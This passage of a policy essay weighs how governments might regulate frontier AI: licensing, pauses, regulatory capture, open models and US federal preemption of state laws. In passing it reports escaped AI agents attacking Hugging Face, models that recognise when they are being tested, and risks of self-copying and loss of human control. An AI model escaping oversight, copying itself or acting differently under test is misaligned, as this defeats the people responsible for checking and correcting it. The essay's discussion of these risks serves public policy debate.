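Burnham's warning drew on a letter of 29 November from AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

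The directors were also worried about research that AI does only in part. Inc. Russia reports that they feared AI would write more code and run more experiments than people could check. Companies would then have to rely on other AI systems to check the work, and any mistakes those systems missed could affect the next generation of models. On average, each OpenAI researcher now directs AI agents that do almost six eight-hour workdays' worth of work every day, up from about half a workday's worth at the start of the year. The METR and Redwood investigators had already faced this problem when they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of the attack.

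Burnham's guardrails are goals that don't specify who would have to do what. The independent experts who "can" check developers might be inspectors with legal powers or, as now, people the company invites in. AISI planned to publish voluntary draft standards within weeks on monitoring models, openness about automated research and managing risk. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of Datactic, suggested in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that Britain should make transparency a condition of operating there. This would give the guardrails some force, though a developer might respond by keeping its newest models out of the country.

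The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services, including health, to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If escaped AI agents attacked a hospital, the hospital would have to report it by that deadline, but the government has announced no equivalent requirement for the company whose agents did it.

### Whether to act before the evidence is complete

AISI's letter can be cited both for regulating now and for waiting. Supporters of immediate regulation can point out that laws take a long time. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, more than 18 months before it takes effect. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about 14-fold in 18 months. Developers also use their best models internally for months before release, so the government would learn of new dangers late.

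A coalition of campaign groups made the same case to the US Senate on 16 September, the day of the mathematicians' letter to the Royal Society. In a letter published by ARI (2026), the coalition argued that the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' testimony already justified binding standards. It wanted the government to set them because companies decide how much to reveal when disclosure is voluntary.

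The argument for waiting to regulate is that nobody knows which rules would work. AISI's directors acknowledged that progress could be slowed by shortages of computing power or data, or by AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. They also acknowledged that many of their figures came from the developers' own estimates. The House of Lords Library describes the likelihood of losing control of AI as uncertain. Laws can also go out of date quickly. If Parliament had fixed a set of safety tests in 2023, companies might still have to run them on models that can now recognise when they are being tested.

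Semafor's columnist compares today's AI models to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of new science and regulation. But Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, before that science had matured. The columnist also concedes that if humanity could lose control of AI, people could not safely learn from their mistakes in the usual way.

British ministers have long accepted that they can't wait for certainty. Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote in 2025 that the full extent of the risks was unknown but that the country could not ignore them. Waiting will improve the evidence only if somebody collects it, and the developers hold most of it. Governments could start with rules that produce evidence, such as rules that require incident reports, access for independent researchers, and tests that a regulator can update. If the danger turns out to be small, these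 rules will have been a small burden. Licences are harder to justify on present evidence. A legislature could still give a regulator the power to require them and state when the regulator may use it, so that legislators would not have to write the law in the weeks after a disaster.

### Regulating uses instead

Many people would prefer to regulate how people use AI. According to Westminster Brief, the British government told the House of Lords in January 2026 that existing expert regulators would oversee AI, informed by AISI's findings. Under this approach nobody has to define a frontier model, and the rules can fit the setting. A model that invents a fact in a short story does no harm, but the same mistake in medical notes could kill the patient. Scientists can also develop new models without asking permission.

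However, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no customer and didn't work in any particular sector, so no hospital or bank regulator would have been responsible for them. Regulating only how AI is used is also inefficient when the fault lies in the model, because a thousand firms might each have to discover and work around a flaw that the developer could fix once.

Supporters can reply that hacking is already a crime and that victims can sue. The threat of a lawsuit should make a company careful about damage it can afford to pay for, but it is a much weaker deterrent against something like a pandemic, which would cost more than any company is worth. A government can use both approaches, and Anderljung and colleagues proposed frontier rules as only one part of a wider AI policy.

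### Slowing development

Others want to slow developers down as well as check them. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, supported the warning Jacob Coxon gave on leaving the company, and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports that Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, then called for a treaty on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The campaign group ControlAI wants Britain to license frontier developers and forbid abilities such as unauthorised self-copying and autonomous self-improvement. In a guest commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, a retiring member of the House of Lords compared the threat from superintelligent AI to nuclear war and argued for a ban.

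In a September essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked companies to coordinate on the pace of progress. In a second essay in November, he proposed principles for legislation, including risk assessments, audits and measures to manage that pace, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. On the day of Burnham's warning, Amodei said Anthropic would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

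The best reason to slow down is that safety work takes time. If testers need eight weeks to examine a model and a developer finishes a new one every six, the testers fall two weeks further behind with each model. Hiring more testers is hard because few people have the skills. If AI speeds up building models more than it speeds up testing them, the testers will fall behind faster.

The usual objection to a slowdown is that rivals would not join it. Donald Trump has dismissed calls for a slowdown that might let China gain ground, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. The objection is serious if one country slows down alone, but less so if several agree to slow down together. A country would also gain little from being the first to build a system it could not control. But an agreement needs inspectors who can detect cheating, and Brundage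 and colleagues estimate that audits that strict may not be feasible before late 2027.

A company can slow down without waiting for a treaty, as Anthropic did for six weeks. Outsiders can't tell how much the delay improved the model's safety, but it suggests that a company can manage a short pause. If the leading companies agreed on a joint pause, they might break competition law, and they would have an incentive to choose terms that protected their lead. Governments would therefore have to set or at least approve the terms.

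### Capture, small firms and open models

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Anderljung and colleagues warned that this is more likely when officials know less than the industry. They suggested drawing on independent experts, rotating staff and making former officials wait before taking jobs with companies they had regulated. Expertise is hard to find outside the industry because nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, according to Hatheway. AISI has recruited people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, many of whom took a pay cut. These recruits know how the laboratories work, but some may hope to work there again.

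The risk of regulatory capture is a good reason to publish a regulator's decisions and let independent scientists criticise them, but it does not justify having no regulator, because the companies would then write all their own rules.

A second worry is that regulation will be too costly for small firms. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), an American technology trade group, said in a debate on 1 December that inconsistent state laws could be especially costly for smaller businesses. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that one of his examples was online age checks. The point is fair for laws of that kind but has little to do with frontier rules, because a firm that can't afford hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model will not cross a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. New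 competitors that do cross it may struggle, and Anderljung and colleagues suggested that governments subsidise their compliance costs.

Open models are harder to regulate, because an order to withdraw one is nearly useless once people have copies. A careful regulator would therefore want a model tested before its weights were released, including tests of what it could do with its safeguards removed. Some developers might stop publishing their best models as a result, and scientists would be unable to study those models as closely as they have studied Ai2's Olmo. For now the loss would be small, because Olmo is far from the frontier. The loss would grow if open models reached a regulatory threshold that legislators had failed to update.

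### Competition between states

American companies would like one national law instead of up to 50 different ones. CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Most of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure depends on CCIA's assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out.

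Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has not passed a law to replace them. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill with thresholds like California's. The White House called it "unfixable" and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The House draft of June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fiefia said in the December debate that three years is "a lifetime in AI".

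The FRONTIER Act, the bill that grew out of the draft, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the Californian and New York laws. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed a federal floor, which would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, and Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-sponsor. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) add in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her new version would require disclosure and audits when AI helps to build its successors.

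Senate negotiators took a different approach in September. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws. A safety campaigner might accept that trade, since no state law described here includes a power to block a model. If federal law instead set a minimum that states could exceed, companies would face different rules in different states. A large developer would probably follow the strictest rules, and a company that can afford a frontier model can manage that cost.

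Countries compete as well, and a developer can threaten to release its models elsewhere. The EU can resist such threats more easily than Britain because few companies would give up such a large market. Britain therefore has more to gain from an international agreement, which may be one reason Burnham took his guardrails to the G20 first.

### Who has endorsed these proposals

Scientific societies have formally backed very few proposals for state regulation of frontier developers. The Royal Statistical Society's request for powers to demand evidence is not aimed at these developers. In 2025 it suggested a statutory AISI, which resembles part of ControlAI's plan, but its 2026 papers do not include the idea. The American Statistical Association has asked for voluntary guidelines. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the Leiden Declaration's general call for regulation, and Britain's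 four national academies supported safety standards without asking for a regulator.

The other proposals came from governments, companies, campaigners and individual scientists. Governments wrote the laws in Europe, California and New York, and Burnham's guardrails are British government policy. Amodei speaks for a company that the rules would cover. The mathematicians who wrote to the Royal Society signed as individuals and asked it to raise the alarm, not to support licensing. None of these societies appears to have adopted a call for licences, compulsory safety cases or a slowdown. A minister who says scientists want frontier developers licensed is therefore relying on individuals, and some of the first to argue for licensing worked for the developers.
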